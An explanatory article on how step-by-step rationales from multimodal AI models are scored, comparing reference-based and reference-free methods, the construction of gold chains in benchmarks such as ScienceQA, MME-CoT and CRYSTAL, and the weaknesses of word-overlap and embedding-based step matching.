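# Scoring step-by-step rationales about images with and without a reference chain

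## What a rationale scorer does and the two ways it can be wrong

Multimodal models are AI systems that accept images as well as text. When asked a question about a photograph, a chart or an X-ray, such a model can write out its reasoning step by step before answering. These steps form the model's rationale, or chain. Description steps state what the image shows ("the bar for 2021 stands at 40"), while reasoning steps draw a conclusion from earlier steps, the question or background knowledge ("so sales rose by 30"). A single sentence can do both.

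A rationale scorer judges a chain of reasoning steps, giving either a verdict on each step or one number for the whole chain. Researchers use these scores to compare models, choose among candidate chains and reward models during training. Reference-based scoring compares the chain with one or more gold chains, which are sequences of steps, written or checked by people, that lead to the right answer. *MME-CoT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this method. Reference-free scoring uses a rubric, a language or multimodal model prompted to act as judge, or a model trained to score steps, with no gold chain. *MiCEval* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2024) is reference-free.

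### One chart, three chains

Suppose a bar chart shows sales of 40 in 2021, 55 in 2022 and 70 in 2023, and the question is how much sales rose from 2021 to 2023. Here are three chains a model might write.

- Chain A, the gold chain: sales in 2021 were 40; sales in 2023 were 70; the rise is 30.
- Chain B: sales in 2022 exceeded 2021 by 15; sales in 2023 exceeded 2022 by 15; the rise is 30.
- Chain C: sales in 2021 were 45; sales in 2023 were 75; the rise is 30.

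All three chains end in 30, so a benchmark that checks only the answer gives them equal marks. Chain B is sound. It works out the rise one year at a time and never states the height of a bar. Chain C reads both bars 5 too high, and the errors cancel in the subtraction.

A scorer that compares rationales with chain A may reject B because two of B's three steps have no counterpart in A. Marking down a sound step or chain is a false rejection. A scorer that reads only the text may accept C because 75 minus 45 is 30 and the steps are consistent with each other. Giving credit to a step or chain that contains a mistake is a missed error.

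Reference-based scorers usually report three figures:

- Precision is the share of the model's steps that match the gold chain or are otherwise correct.
- Recall is the share of the gold steps that appear in the model's chain.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR/(P + R).

Under strict matching, a step earns credit only if the gold chain contains the same statement. Chains B and C each share one statement with gold chain A ("the rise is 30"), so both get a precision, recall and F1 of 1/3, even though B is valid and C is faulty. A looser matcher that scores similarity of wording could even rank C above B, because C's step "sales in 2021 were 45" differs from the gold step by one digit, while B's opening step differs from it in most of its words.

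### How often right answers hide wrong steps

Chain C is invented, but models do reach right answers in similar ways. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines correct answers to text-only mathematics problems from a small model trained only on final-answer rewards, and sorts the faults behind them into six types. One is numerical coincidence, as when a solver reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the two sixes. Another is an error that does not affect the final answer, as when the solver finds x = −5 instead of 5 but the question asks for |x|. In a "miracle step", the correct result appears after a passage that does not lead to it. Memorization may explain some miracle steps. When the model had to answer without any working, the right answer was among its 64 most likely candidates for 83% of the miracle-step problems,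 compared with 63% of problems with other faults.

Stronger models also reached right answers through unsound reasoning, though less often. On a set of 32 hard questions, the reasoning was unsound for 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. Mang and colleagues had picked those questions because their small model's reasoning was unsound every time it answered them correctly, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary questions.

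Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) later found this fault less often in questions that had not been selected for it. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, they collected 237 solutions to text-only physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 that reached the right answer, 24 contained a false step. In 22 of these, the answer did not depend on the mistake. The model had repaired it or made it while exploring, or the mistake concerned a side claim or was a slip in numbers or algebra too small to change the result. Only the other two solutions lacked a valid argument. One was for a question about whether a resonance frequency moves up or down when a player fits a mute to a violin bridge. The model argued that the amplitude falls and answered "down". The frequency does fall, but for a different reason.

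So the size of the problem depends a good deal on whether a scorer should penalize every false statement or only those the answer depends on. Chain C fails under either standard, because its answer depends entirely on the two false numbers.

A rationale about an image can also misread the image. In 2024 *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* examined the rationales that GPT-4V, an early multimodal version of GPT-4, wrote for the image quiz of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model chose the right option 81.6% of the time, slightly more often than physicians. In 35.5% of the cases where it chose correctly, its rationale was flawed, most often in its reading of the image (27.2%). Zhou and colleagues found a similar gap for GPT-4o on a mix of visual questions, where 90.9% of its answers were right but only 77.6% of its chains were fully correct.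 Their standard also fails a chain for an irrelevant or repetitive step, so some of that gap is due to padding rather than error.

Newer models have replaced both of these, and more recent studies test models without the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 the questions from six visual benchmarks without the pictures. The models kept on average 70 to 80% of their usual accuracy. They also confidently described the missing images, and Asadi and colleagues saw no noticeable difference between these descriptions and ones based on real images. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) covers ten other domains and reports that on 46.1% of the questions, at least one of five models answers correctly without the image. This figure is not directly comparable with the 70 to 80%, which is a share of each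 model's own accuracy. Because models can often answer correctly without the image, a right answer is weak evidence that the description steps before it are true.

A correct final answer is still some evidence that the steps are sound. In *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026), a benchmark of science and mathematics problems with images, chains that ended in the right answer consistently received higher step scores than chains that did not. Answer accuracy may therefore work tolerably well for ranking strong models against weak ones, but it is much less useful for judging a particular chain.

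Some of these chains are easy to catch. In an example from *Beyond Final Answers* (Barrios and Jin, 2026), a model correctly picks the smallest of three game consoles, but its rationale includes the false claim that this console is larger than the others. The chain's reference-based score is an F1 of 0.15, though a reader with neither the picture nor a gold chain would also notice the contradiction. Chain C has no such contradiction, and its faults show only when someone compares its numbers with the chart.

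### What counts as a mistake

How to label the last step of chain C depends on the standard used. "The rise is 30" is true of the chart and follows from the two steps before it, but those steps are false. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes the difficulty as a choice between a step's local correctness and its contribution to the final answer. It discards everything after the first incorrect step, which would leave only the first step of chain C. Zhou and colleagues told their annotators to mark a step incorrect if it follows from incorrect information, so all three steps of C fail under their rule. Yeadon and colleagues recorded only the first false step. A judge that approves the last step of C therefore misses an error under Zhou and colleagues' rule, while the other two approaches don't label that step at all.

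*MMErroR* (2026), a benchmark of deliberately faulty chains, has a category for this kind of error, in which the image is misread but the reasoning that follows is mostly correct given the misreading. These chains all end in a wrong answer, so checking the answer would catch them, but Chain C would pass that check.

Studies also disagree about whether omissions are errors. The annotators in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) counted a skipped essential step as a fault even when the answer was right, but could overlook minor errors that did not affect the answer. Yeadon and colleagues instead counted any false equation as an error, but not a missing proof.

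"False positive" has at least three meanings in this literature. Mang and colleagues use it for a right answer reached by unsound steps. In Barrios and Jin's formulas, it is a step that matches nothing in the reference, which would include two good steps of chain B. Yeadon and colleagues, whose judges look for errors, use it for a sound solution that the judge flags. "Recall" also varies, meaning either the share of gold steps that a chain covers or the share of faulty chains that a judge catches. The terms "false rejection" and "missed error" avoid this confusion because they describe what went wrong.

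A scorer can achieve a low rate of one error by accepting a high rate of the other, so both rates are needed to judge it. Among the judges that Yeadon and colleagues tested without showing them the right answer, DeepSeek V4 Flash missed only 2.8% of the faulty solutions, but it flagged nearly everything and so rejected 92.2% of the sound ones. Fable 5, the best judge overall, missed 27.4% of the faulty solutions and rejected 3.9% of the sound ones. Ranking the judges by missed errors alone would have put DeepSeek V4 Flash first.

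### Answer, chain and description as references

A "reference" can be the right answer, a gold chain, or a reference description, which is a checked written account of what matters in the image. For the chart, these would be the number 30, chain A, and the statement that sales were 40, 55 and 70. Each helps a scorer in a different way, as the table shows for a careful scorer that reads only text.

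| What the scorer has besides the question and the chain | Chain B (valid) | Chain C (misread) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Steps are consistent; accepted | Steps are consistent; accepted |
| The right answer | Answer agrees; accepted | Answer agrees; accepted |
| Gold chain A | Two steps without a match; may be rejected | Two readings conflict with A; can be caught |
| Reference description | Both differences check out; accepted | 45 and 75 contradict it; caught |

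In this example the description does best, but only because it covers the whole chart. If an annotator had written down only the facts that chain A uses, the description would leave out the bar for 2022, and the scorer could not confirm either of the first two steps in B. Gold chains have a similar gap, and Barrios and Jin concede that their references may not capture every valid path.

Published scorers often fall between these categories. Jiang and colleagues remark that earlier judges applied criteria of their own "using only the final answer as a reference". Such judges are reference-free in that they have no gold chain, but they do see the answer. The judges of Zhou and colleagues are more fully reference-free, because their prompts include the image, the question and the steps but neither the right answer nor a gold chain. In *Faithful-MR1* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash lists "gold visual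 facts" for each problem from the image and the right answer, and the evaluation measures how many of those facts a response mentions and how many it goes on to use. The reference here is a description that prescribes no route to the answer, although the model that wrote it had seen the answer.

Showing a judge the answer helps it spot solutions whose conclusion is wrong, but it can only reassure the judge about chain C. Yeadon and colleagues found no evidence that seeing the answer helped their judges catch errors in solutions whose answer was right. The answer provided may also be wrong. Of 99 physics questions the same team reviewed closely, 16 had an official answer that was incorrect or physically defective.

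### Correct steps and the computation behind them

Rationale scoring, in the sense used here, checks only whether the steps of a chain are correct. Whether they reveal the computation that produced the answer is a separate question, which researchers call faithfulness. A model could recall the answer from its training data and then write chain A word for word, and a scorer would still be right to pass every step.

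A model's written explanation can also be wrong when its internal processing picked out the right part of the image. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026), which tests how models explain the differences between paired images, documents cases where a model attends to the correct region and then writes an explanation that conflicts with it. A scorer should still mark that explanation as wrong.

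## Where gold chains come from

Reference-based scoring needs a gold chain for every question, and writing thousands of them by hand is slow. The first large collection of questions with images and explanations took its text from a school publisher. Since 2025 researchers have mostly let a model draft the chain and asked people to correct it. In one of the newest collections, people do little more than accept or reject what several models have produced together. The method decides which steps the chain includes, and therefore which steps a scorer will look for.

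### Explanations written for pupils

Lu, Mishra and colleagues (2022) introduced ScienceQA, a set of 21,208 multiple-choice questions for grades 1 to 12, in *Learn to Explain*. They downloaded the problems from IXL Learning, an online learning platform, and used simple rules to split each one into parts, including the question, image, options, answer, lecture and worked solution. Experts corrected faulty items, but nobody wrote the explanations to be used for scoring AI models.

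An image accompanies 48.7% of the questions, more often a diagram than a photograph. Explanations accompany 90.5% of all questions and average 48 words. Lectures, which give the general background, accompany 83.9% and average 125 words. In one example, a baby opens a cabinet door and the question concerns the force from the baby's hand. The lecture defines forces, pushes and pulls. The explanation applies these definitions: the hand exerts a force, the door opens toward the hand, so the force is a pull.

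The 17,798 questions share only 261 lectures, so each lecture serves about 68 questions on average and can hardly mention anything specific to one picture. Lu and colleagues tested how lectures and explanations affect the accuracy of GPT-3, an early text-only language model that received a machine-written caption in place of each image. GPT-3 answered 74.0% of the questions correctly. Adding the lecture left it at 73.6%, while adding the explanation raised it to 94.0%. The explanations evidently contain most of what a reader needs to pick the answer, and often the answer itself.

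An explanation that is useful for teaching may include sentences that aren't necessary steps. A pupil may need a reminder of what a force is, but a model that writes "the door moves toward the baby, so this is a pull" has included everything the answer depends on. It would still lose marks if a scorer treated the definition as a required step. A teacher may also leave out something a child can see at a glance, so the gold chain omits a fact that a model could misread.

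The publisher's phrasing also skews scores that reward matching the reference's wording. Lu and colleagues trained UnifiedQA, a smaller language model, on the ScienceQA explanations and compared it with GPT-3, which was given only two examples. UnifiedQA's explanations were far closer to the originals in wording, scoring 0.370 against 0.052 on BLEU-4, a measure of shared word sequences. But human raters judged 65.2% of GPT-3's explanations relevant, correct and complete, against 56.9% of UnifiedQA's.

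### Selecting questions that need the picture

In *M3CoT*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2024) argued that ScienceQA was too easy a test of reasoning about images. Some of its illustrated questions can be answered from the text alone. In one, the phrase "supports the plant" reveals the answer. Others only require recognizing something in the image, such as a feather. The researchers estimated that only about 8% of ScienceQA's questions require several steps that combine image and text. ScienceQA also had no mathematics or commonsense questions.

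Part of M3CoT comes from filtering ScienceQA. A script removed questions without images, and experts removed those whose image was irrelevant. Another script dropped questions whose rationale had fewer than two steps. Experts then read the remaining questions and rationales with the images hidden, and judged whether a solver would have to look at the image more than once. They then viewed the image to confirm their decision. Formally, a question qualifies if at least two steps of its chain depend on the image.

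To fill the missing subjects, Chen and colleagues used two other datasets. MATH contains text-only mathematics problems with written solutions, so they converted its geometry and formula code into pictures and had a language model write the answer options. Sherlock contains photographs with annotated visual clues, which a language model used to write whole questions. Annotators revised the rationales for accuracy and coherence, then reviewed all the data twice, keeping an item if at least two of them agreed. Their agreement reached a kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The work took roughly 510 hours.

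M3CoT's stated total is 11,459 questions, although its three splits add up to 11,329. Its chains average 10.9 steps and 294 words, compared with 2.5 steps and 48 words in ScienceQA.

Part of this increase comes from how the questions were selected. An automatic filter kept a ScienceQA question only if its existing explanation was long enough, so it removed hard questions with short explanations before any expert saw them. A long gold chain is therefore not reliable evidence that a question is hard.

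The filter also relies on what experts believe a solver needs. A model may have learned more than the expert expects, or may use patterns in the answer options. *Mirage* showed that models can often answer without the picture, and a person reading the question might not notice this.

M3CoT is now dated as a test of answers. In 2024 the best model, GPT-4V, answered 62.6% of the questions correctly when told to reason step by step, compared with 91.2% for people. *Cognitive Chain-of-Thought (CoCoT)* (2025) reports newer results for two of M3CoT's topics, social science and social commonsense. Gemini 3.0 Flash scored 81.8% on the two combined without the step-by-step instruction. Also without it, GPT-4V had scored 44% on social science and 68% on social commonsense, compared with 88% and 94% for people.

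### Model drafts corrected by people

VRC-Bench, introduced in *LlamaV-o1* (2025), takes over 1,000 questions from existing benchmarks on subjects such as charts, scanned documents, medical images and cultural knowledge. GPT-4o, a multimodal model from OpenAI, wrote the reasoning steps and the answers. Verifiers then checked the chains, corrected mistakes and added missing steps. They discarded questions whose chains still had fewer than three steps, except for some mathematics problems that take two. This left 4,173 steps, or about four per question.

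The verifiers had to correct more than 25% of the data, so GPT-4o's drafts would have made poor references without a human check. Up to three quarters of the data may be unchanged from those drafts.

Someone who verifies a drafted chain looks for mistakes and, if there are none, has little reason to think of another way to solve the problem. Suppose GPT-4o had drafted chain B, which adds up the yearly increases, for the bar chart in the previous section. A verifier would have found nothing wrong, so chain B would have become the gold chain, and chain A, which subtracts one bar from the other, would have had two unmatched steps. A scorer can therefore reject a sound solution only because the drafting model happened to write a different one.

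### Drafts that start from the known answer

For MME-CoT, Jiang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the correct answer along with the question, because this produced more accurate rationales than the question alone. Annotators then drew on the draft rationale, rather than only correcting it, to list the key steps, defined as those needed to reach the right answer. If GPT-4o did not produce a reasonable rationale, the annotators solved the problem themselves. They reduced each step to its core statement and had to supply every solution when a problem had more than one.

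MME-CoT has 3,865 key steps for its 837 reasoning questions, or 4.6 per question. Of these, 2,667 are conclusions and 1,198 describe something in the image. The final answer counts as a conclusion, so at least a fifth of the key steps are answers. The other 293 questions test perception and have no key steps.

This procedure directly addresses the problem of the school explanation, because annotators remove anything a solver doesn't need. They can still misjudge what is necessary, especially when they haven't thought of a second method.

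Starting from the answer carries a different risk, that the model will rationalize. Suppose it is given that sales rose by 30 and misreads the 2021 bar as 45. It can still get 30 by reading the 2023 bar as 75, which produces chain C. The known answer fixes the difference between the two bars but not the height of either. An annotator who checks only that the steps lead to 30 would pass this chain, so someone has to check the readings against the chart. Giving the model the answer probably reduces the number of bad drafts while making the remaining errors harder to notice.

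The risk is worse if the official answer is wrong, as Yeadon and colleagues found for some of their physics questions. No sound chain leads to a wrong answer, so a drafting model given a wrong answer has to introduce an error to reach it.

Medical images invite the same kind of rationalizing. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *M3CoTBench*, a different team from the one behind MME-CoT, assembled 1,079 questions with images from 55 public medical datasets. (The name resembles M3CoT, but the two are unrelated.) GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro received the image, the question, the answer and any useful labels from the source dataset. Each filled in a template with up to four steps:

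1. The type of examination, such as a photograph of the retina.
2. The key visual features, such as a raised area in the upper retina.
3. The conclusion, such as retinal detachment.
4. Further medical analysis, such as how the detachment harms vision.

A question about the type of examination needs only the first two steps, and a diagnosis needs three. GPT-4o combined the two drafts into one chain.

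A model given the diagnosis can list its textbook features whether or not they are visible in the image. The review is therefore more extensive than in the other sets. A medically trained student corrected each draft, GPT-4o checked it again, and a specialist in the relevant kind of imaging examined every step GPT-4o had flagged. Finally, experts read every sample.

The template came from interviews with clinicians, radiologists and sonographers at five hospitals, and most of the clinicians described this order of work. Some said they start with an intuitive guess and then look for features that confirm it. Juntao Jiang and colleagues believe their annotations allow for that. But the gold chain lists the features before the conclusion, so a scorer that checks order could penalize a normal way for doctors to reason.

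*BLINK-Twice* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built on 345 photographs that mislead at first sight, such as one in which a dog sits in front of a man's face so that he seems to wear a dog mask. A person first wrote down what each photograph appears to show and what it really shows. GPT-4o then wrote a chain in five stages: first impression, source of the confusion, detailed visual clues, true situation and answer. Five annotators reviewed the chains in at least two rounds, which took 60 hours.

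The gold chains contain 1,725 steps, exactly five for each original photograph, although the benchmark has 896 questions and another 103 edited images. Only the visual clues and the true situation count as key steps. A person has already established the true situation, so GPT-4o is unlikely to misread the main point. But GPT-4o still chooses the clues, and more than one detail can reveal an illusion. For example, a model might notice the dog's paws where the gold chain mentions the man's shoulders.

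### One chain merged from four models

CRYSTAL, Barrios and Jin's benchmark of 6,372 questions, depends least on human work. Four open models from different families (Qwen2.5-VL-72B, InternVL3-76B, Gemma3-27B and Llama-4-Maverick) each receive the question, the image and the answer, and write their own steps. The procedure borrows from the Delphi method, in which experts give opinions independently and revise them after seeing a summary of the group's views.

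A program turns every step into a vector that represents its meaning and compares the vectors by cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when two steps mean nearly the same thing. It links any two steps whose similarity passes a threshold, and all steps connected by such links form a cluster. From each cluster it keeps the step with the most typical wording, which is the step x with the lowest average of 1 − sim(x, y) over the steps y in the cluster. It then puts the remaining steps in order.

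A fifth model, Molmo-72B, checks the merged chain for logic, coherence, agreement with the image and consistency with the answer. If the chain fails, the four models start again. A trained annotator makes the final check. Fewer than 5% of examples failed it and went back to the beginning.

That rejection rate is much lower than the 25% correction rate in VRC-Bench, but the two rates measure different things. VRC-Bench's verifiers could repair a single step or improve its wording, while CRYSTAL's annotator could only accept or reject a whole chain. There was also far more to read in CRYSTAL, which contains about 74,000 reference steps, or 11.6 per question. Some of the difference may come from better drafts and some from a coarser check, but we can't tell from the rejection rate alone how much each contributes.

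Merging can add steps that no single solution needs. If one model wrote chain A for the bar chart and another wrote chain B, the merged chain could contain five statements:

- sales in 2021 were 40
- sales in 2023 were 70
- sales in 2022 exceeded 2021 by 15
- sales in 2023 exceeded 2022 by 15
- the rise is 30

Both original chains are complete and correct, but each covers only three of the five, so each would get a precision of 1, a recall of 0.6 and an F1 of 0.75.

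As Barrios and Jin describe the procedure, every cluster contributes a step to the chain, and a step that only one model wrote forms its own cluster. The clustering therefore doesn't remove uncommon steps, although they liken it to self-consistency voting, which samples several solutions and keeps the most common answer. They aim for a sequence of minimal, necessary steps, but the annotator checks only whether the visual claims are visible, the transitions are sound and the steps yield the answer, so a superfluous step passes if it is true.

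Clustering can also remove a step that a solution needs. The two statements about an increase of 15 differ only in their years, so a program might treat them as paraphrases and keep only one. Two steps that don't resemble each other can even end up in the same cluster if each is similar to a third.

The published examples suggest that unnecessary steps are common. For a question about which way a dog is walking, the six reference steps include the direction of the head, the orientation of the body, motion blur and the line of the leash, though the head and body would be enough for most people. For a question about whether the "Z" key is visible in a photograph of a keyboard, the reference takes ten steps to reach the answer "no", and several of them name other keys.

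GPT-5's results also support this. It was the most accurate of the 20 models tested, with 58.0% of answers right, but it wrote only 5.3 steps per question and covered 48% of the reference steps. Barrios and Jin interpret such low coverage as genuine omission, and argue that fuller coverage is possible because Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 77%. But Gemini wrote 17.1 steps per question, so its result shows only that a long enough chain can include most of the reference steps, not that a good solution must.

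Researchers can thus make very different gold chains for the same source material. CRYSTAL takes 2,017 of its questions from ScienceQA, where explanations average 2.5 steps by Chen and colleagues' count. One of CRYSTAL's ScienceQA examples asks which organism in a food web contains matter from lichen, and its reference has 15 steps. The essential reasoning is just that an arrow runs from the lichen to the mushroom and that arrows show where matter goes. Chen and colleagues divide text into steps by a different rule, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a gap this wide probably reflects how researchers made the chains more than how hard the questions are.

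### Where the image facts are recorded

The table compares the seven sets. Step counts for VRC-Bench and MME-CoT are total steps divided by the number of questions, and word counts per step are also calculated by division.

| Set | Who wrote the chain | Who checked it | Chains per question | Steps per chain and their length | Image facts recorded separately? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | School publisher | Experts corrected faulty items | One, for 90.5% of questions | 2.5 steps, about 19 words each | No |
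| M3CoT | Earlier datasets, with a language model's help for new subjects | Annotators, with two rechecks | One | 10.9 steps, about 27 words each | No |
| VRC-Bench | GPT-4o | Team of verifiers | One | About 4 steps | No |
| MME-CoT | Annotators, from GPT-4o drafts | Annotators | One for each known method | 4.6 key steps per question, in their shortest form | Yes, as labelled key steps and as reference descriptions |
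| M3CoTBench | GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Student, GPT-4o and medical experts | One | 2 to 4 steps, by template | Yes, as one step of the template |
| BLINK-Twice | A person for the central fact, GPT-4o for the rest | Five annotators, at least two rounds | One per original image | 5 steps, 2 of them key | Yes, as the central fact and a stage for clues |
| CRYSTAL | Four open models, merged | Molmo-72B, then an annotator | One | 11.6 steps (range 3 to 42), mostly short phrases | No |

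The last column matters most for misread images. In ScienceQA, M3CoT, VRC-Bench and CRYSTAL, a fact about the picture may appear anywhere in the reference chain, sometimes in the same sentence as a conclusion. If a candidate chain doesn't match such a sentence, a scorer can't tell whether the model misread the picture or reasoned differently from the reference chain. MME-CoT labels its description steps, so a scorer can report the two separately.

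MME-CoT goes further by including reference descriptions, which GPT-4o drafted and annotators verified and corrected. These are separate from the chain, so they can include facts that the gold solution never uses. But they contain only 1,579 items, about 1.9 per question. This is about a third more than the 1,198 image facts among the key steps, so there are few extra facts to confirm the readings in a solution like chain B.

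## How a rationale is compared with a gold chain

A scorer with a gold chain still needs a rule for when a step in the candidate chain matches a gold step. Researchers have counted shared words, compared vectors that represent meaning, and asked a language model either about one step at a time or to rate the whole chain. The bar chart example from the first section illustrates how these methods differ. Chain A is the gold chain (sales were 40 in 2021 and 70 in 2023, so the rise is 30). Chain B is sound but adds two yearly increases of 15, and chain C misreads the two bars as 45 and 75.

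### Shared words

In 2022 Lu and colleagues scored explanations for ScienceQA with measures developed for translations and summaries. BLEU gives the share of the candidate's words that also occur in the reference, with a penalty for candidates that are too short. BLEU-1 counts single words, while BLEU-4 combines the shares for runs of one, two, three and four words. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, even if other words come in between. Recall is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the reference, and precision is its length divided by the length of the candidate.

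These are the scores for the three chains, ignoring punctuation:

| Chain | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (gold) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B (valid) | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| C (misread) | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.86 |

Chain A has 14 words and numbers. C repeats 12 of them in the same order and changes only the two bar heights. B has 18, only 10 of which also occur in A. Word overlap gives "40" no more weight than "were", so the misread chain, C, scores higher than the sound one, B, on all three measures.

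Lu and colleagues also used a similarity score. *DesignQA* (2024), a benchmark on engineering documents, uses the same kind of score and describes how it works. A program called an encoder turns each of the two explanations into a vector, and the score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. Paraphrases can therefore score well. But each explanation has only one vector, so a low score doesn't show which step is wrong, and a single wrong digit in a long text probably changes the score very little.

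Like BLEU-4, the other measures scored UnifiedQA above GPT-3, although human raters rated GPT-3 higher. Lu and colleagues report a ROUGE-L of 0.714 for UnifiedQA and 0.323 for GPT-3, and similarities of 0.811 and 0.595. UnifiedQA had trained on lectures that recur across dozens of questions, so it could probably reproduce long passages of the reference. The version of GPT-3 that wrote an explanation without a lecture also scored slightly higher on BLEU-1 and ROUGE-L than the version that wrote both, but raters found only 52.5% of its explanations relevant, correct and complete, compared with 65.2% for the other version.

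*Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?* (2021), a study of text-only explanations, had already called BLEU only a loose measure of their quality. Some researchers still use such measures. *Scientific Reasoning* (2025) scores reasoning steps with BLEU, ROUGE, cosine similarity and METEOR, another word-matching measure from machine translation. But the newer benchmarks with gold chains mostly compare steps or use a language model as judge.

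### Pairing steps by meaning

CRYSTAL also uses cosine similarity, but between single steps. Barrios and Jin compute its score, Match F1, as follows:

1. An encoder turns every candidate step and every gold step into a vector.
2. A program computes the cosine similarity of every candidate step with every gold step, and discards pairs below 0.35.
3. It pairs the remaining steps greedily, and no step can belong to more than one pair. Greedy pairing normally takes the most similar pair first, then the next most similar pair whose steps are both still free.
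4. Precision is the number of pairs divided by the number of candidate steps. Recall is the number of pairs divided by the number of gold steps.
5. Match F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all questions.

Suppose the encoder's output barely depends on the sales figures. It then represents "sales in 2021 were 45" and "sales in 2021 were 40" almost identically, and likewise the two statements about 2023. All three steps of chain C are matched, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 1. If only B's last step is matched, B scores 1/3. With a matcher that distinguishes the figures, C drops to 1/3 and B stays at 1/3, as under the strict matching in the first section. This method therefore ranks C, the misread chain, either above B, the sound one, or level with it.

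The outcome for B also depends on the threshold. B's first step mentions sales and the year 2021, so its similarity to a gold step could exceed 0.35. If both yearly increases were matched to gold steps this way, B would score 1, but only because the matcher had paired statements that mean different things. A higher threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because C's readings resemble the gold steps more closely than B's increases do, and a threshold high enough to reject C would almost certainly reject B too.

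One published result suggests that the matcher lets many false steps through. LLaVA-v1.6-7B, a small older model, answered only 24.7% of CRYSTAL's questions correctly, yet its precision was 0.961. It wrote 3.9 steps per question, so if every wrong answer came with at least one false step, at least about 19% of its steps would be false, and its precision would be at most about 0.81 if the matcher caught them all. Some wrong answers may follow a chain whose steps are all true but which stops too early, but this would have to be true of most wrong answers to explain a precision of 0.961. In a small human check, too, every disagreement was a match that the annotator rejected.

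Barrios and Jin chose their encoder and threshold after trying four encoders at five thresholds from 0.30 to 0.50. The chosen encoder gave an average F1 of 0.520, compared with 0.471 to 0.479 for the others. A higher average doesn't show that its matches are better, since a more lenient encoder would also raise the scores. The ranking of the models stayed the same in all 20 settings, which Barrios and Jin take as indirect evidence that the matching agrees with human judgment. But the ranking could also stay the same if all four encoders overlook wrong numbers.

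Allowing each step only one partner also causes false rejections. Suppose a model writes two steps, "sales rose from 40 in 2021 to 70 in 2023" and "the rise is 30". This chain contains everything in A, but its first step can match only one of the two gold readings, so its precision is 1, its recall 2/3 and its F1 0.8. The greedy procedure can also miss a match. If one candidate step resembles gold steps 1 and 2 and is paired with step 1, another candidate step that resembles only step 1 is left without a partner, although pairing the first candidate with step 2 would have matched both.

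This rule limits recall on CRYSTAL because the references are long. GPT-5 averages 5.3 steps per question and the references average 11.6, so GPT-5 could match at most about 46% of the reference steps. Its recall is slightly higher, at 48%, because the benchmark computes recall for each question and then averages the results. GPT-5's recall is therefore about as high as its number of steps allows, however much information each step contains.

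This also explains much of the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini answered slightly fewer questions correctly (55.6% against 58.0%) but had a much higher Match F1 (0.773 against 0.612). Its precision was a little higher (0.978 against 0.925), but most of the gap comes from its higher recall, which was 0.669. It wrote 7.6 steps per question. Its higher score may reflect more complete reasoning, but dividing the same reasoning into more steps would have a similar effect.

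### Penalizing steps out of order

Match F1 is the same whatever order the steps come in. Barrios and Jin therefore add a second score, Ordered Match F1:

Ordered F1 = F1 × (0.7 + 0.3 × share of matched steps in order)

The scorer numbers the candidate's steps as written, then lists the numbers of the matched steps in the order of the gold chain. The share of matched steps that are in order is the length of the longest increasing subsequence in that list, divided by the number of matched steps.

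Suppose a model writes chain A but reads the 2023 bar before the 2021 bar. Numbered by their positions in the gold chain, its steps are 2, 1, 3. The longest rising subsequence has two numbers (2, 3 or 1, 3), so the share is 2/3 and the score is 1 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 2/3) = 0.9. The chain loses a tenth of its score even though the two bars can be read in either order.

Now suppose the model states that the rise is 30 before it reads the two bars. The numbers become 2, 3, 1, the longest rising subsequence again has two numbers, and the score is again 0.9. Stating a conclusion before its evidence therefore lowers the score by the same amount as a harmless swap. Barrios and Jin acknowledge that the score doesn't yet account for which steps depend on which.

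The order penalty doesn't separate B from C either. Under strict matching, each has only one matched step, which can't be out of order, so both stay at 1/3. Under loose matching, all three of C's steps are in the gold order, so C keeps its score of 1.

Barrios and Jin conclude from these scores that models fail to organize their steps into coherent chains. GPT-5-mini has the highest Ordered Match F1, 0.670, but only 56% of its matched steps are in order. It has about seven matched steps per question, and seven steps in random order would average just under 50%. A leading model seems unlikely to order its steps not much better than randomly. More probably, the matcher pairs some steps with the wrong gold steps, or the gold order is partly arbitrary. In the question about which way the dog is walking, for example, a solver could mention the head, the body and the leash in any order.

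### Asking a model about each key step

MME-CoT uses a language model, GPT-4o, for the matching. For recall, Jiang and colleagues give it the question, the right answer, the candidate chain and the key steps, and ask it whether each key step occurs in the chain. A key step also counts if something in the chain directly entails it. The instructions require every detail to match, including specific values, so "45" should not match "40".

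Recall = key steps found in the chain / all key steps

If the annotators listed several methods, recall uses the one that the chain matches best. Steps don't have to match one-to-one, so the short chain that reported both bars in a single step would have a recall of 1 here.

To measure precision, GPT-4o first splits the candidate chain into steps that each contain one conclusion. It labels each step as an image observation, a logical inference or background information. Background information, such as general knowledge or a restatement of the question, doesn't count toward the score.

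Precision = correct observations and inferences / all observations and inferences

A step is correct if it matches the annotated key steps. A step that doesn't match them can still be correct if, judging by the annotations, it is logically valid or faithful to the image, and GPT-4o marks such a step as "Reasonable". The premises and conclusion of a "Reasonable" step must not contradict the annotations, its logic must be valid, and its conclusion must support the right answer or be neutral toward it.

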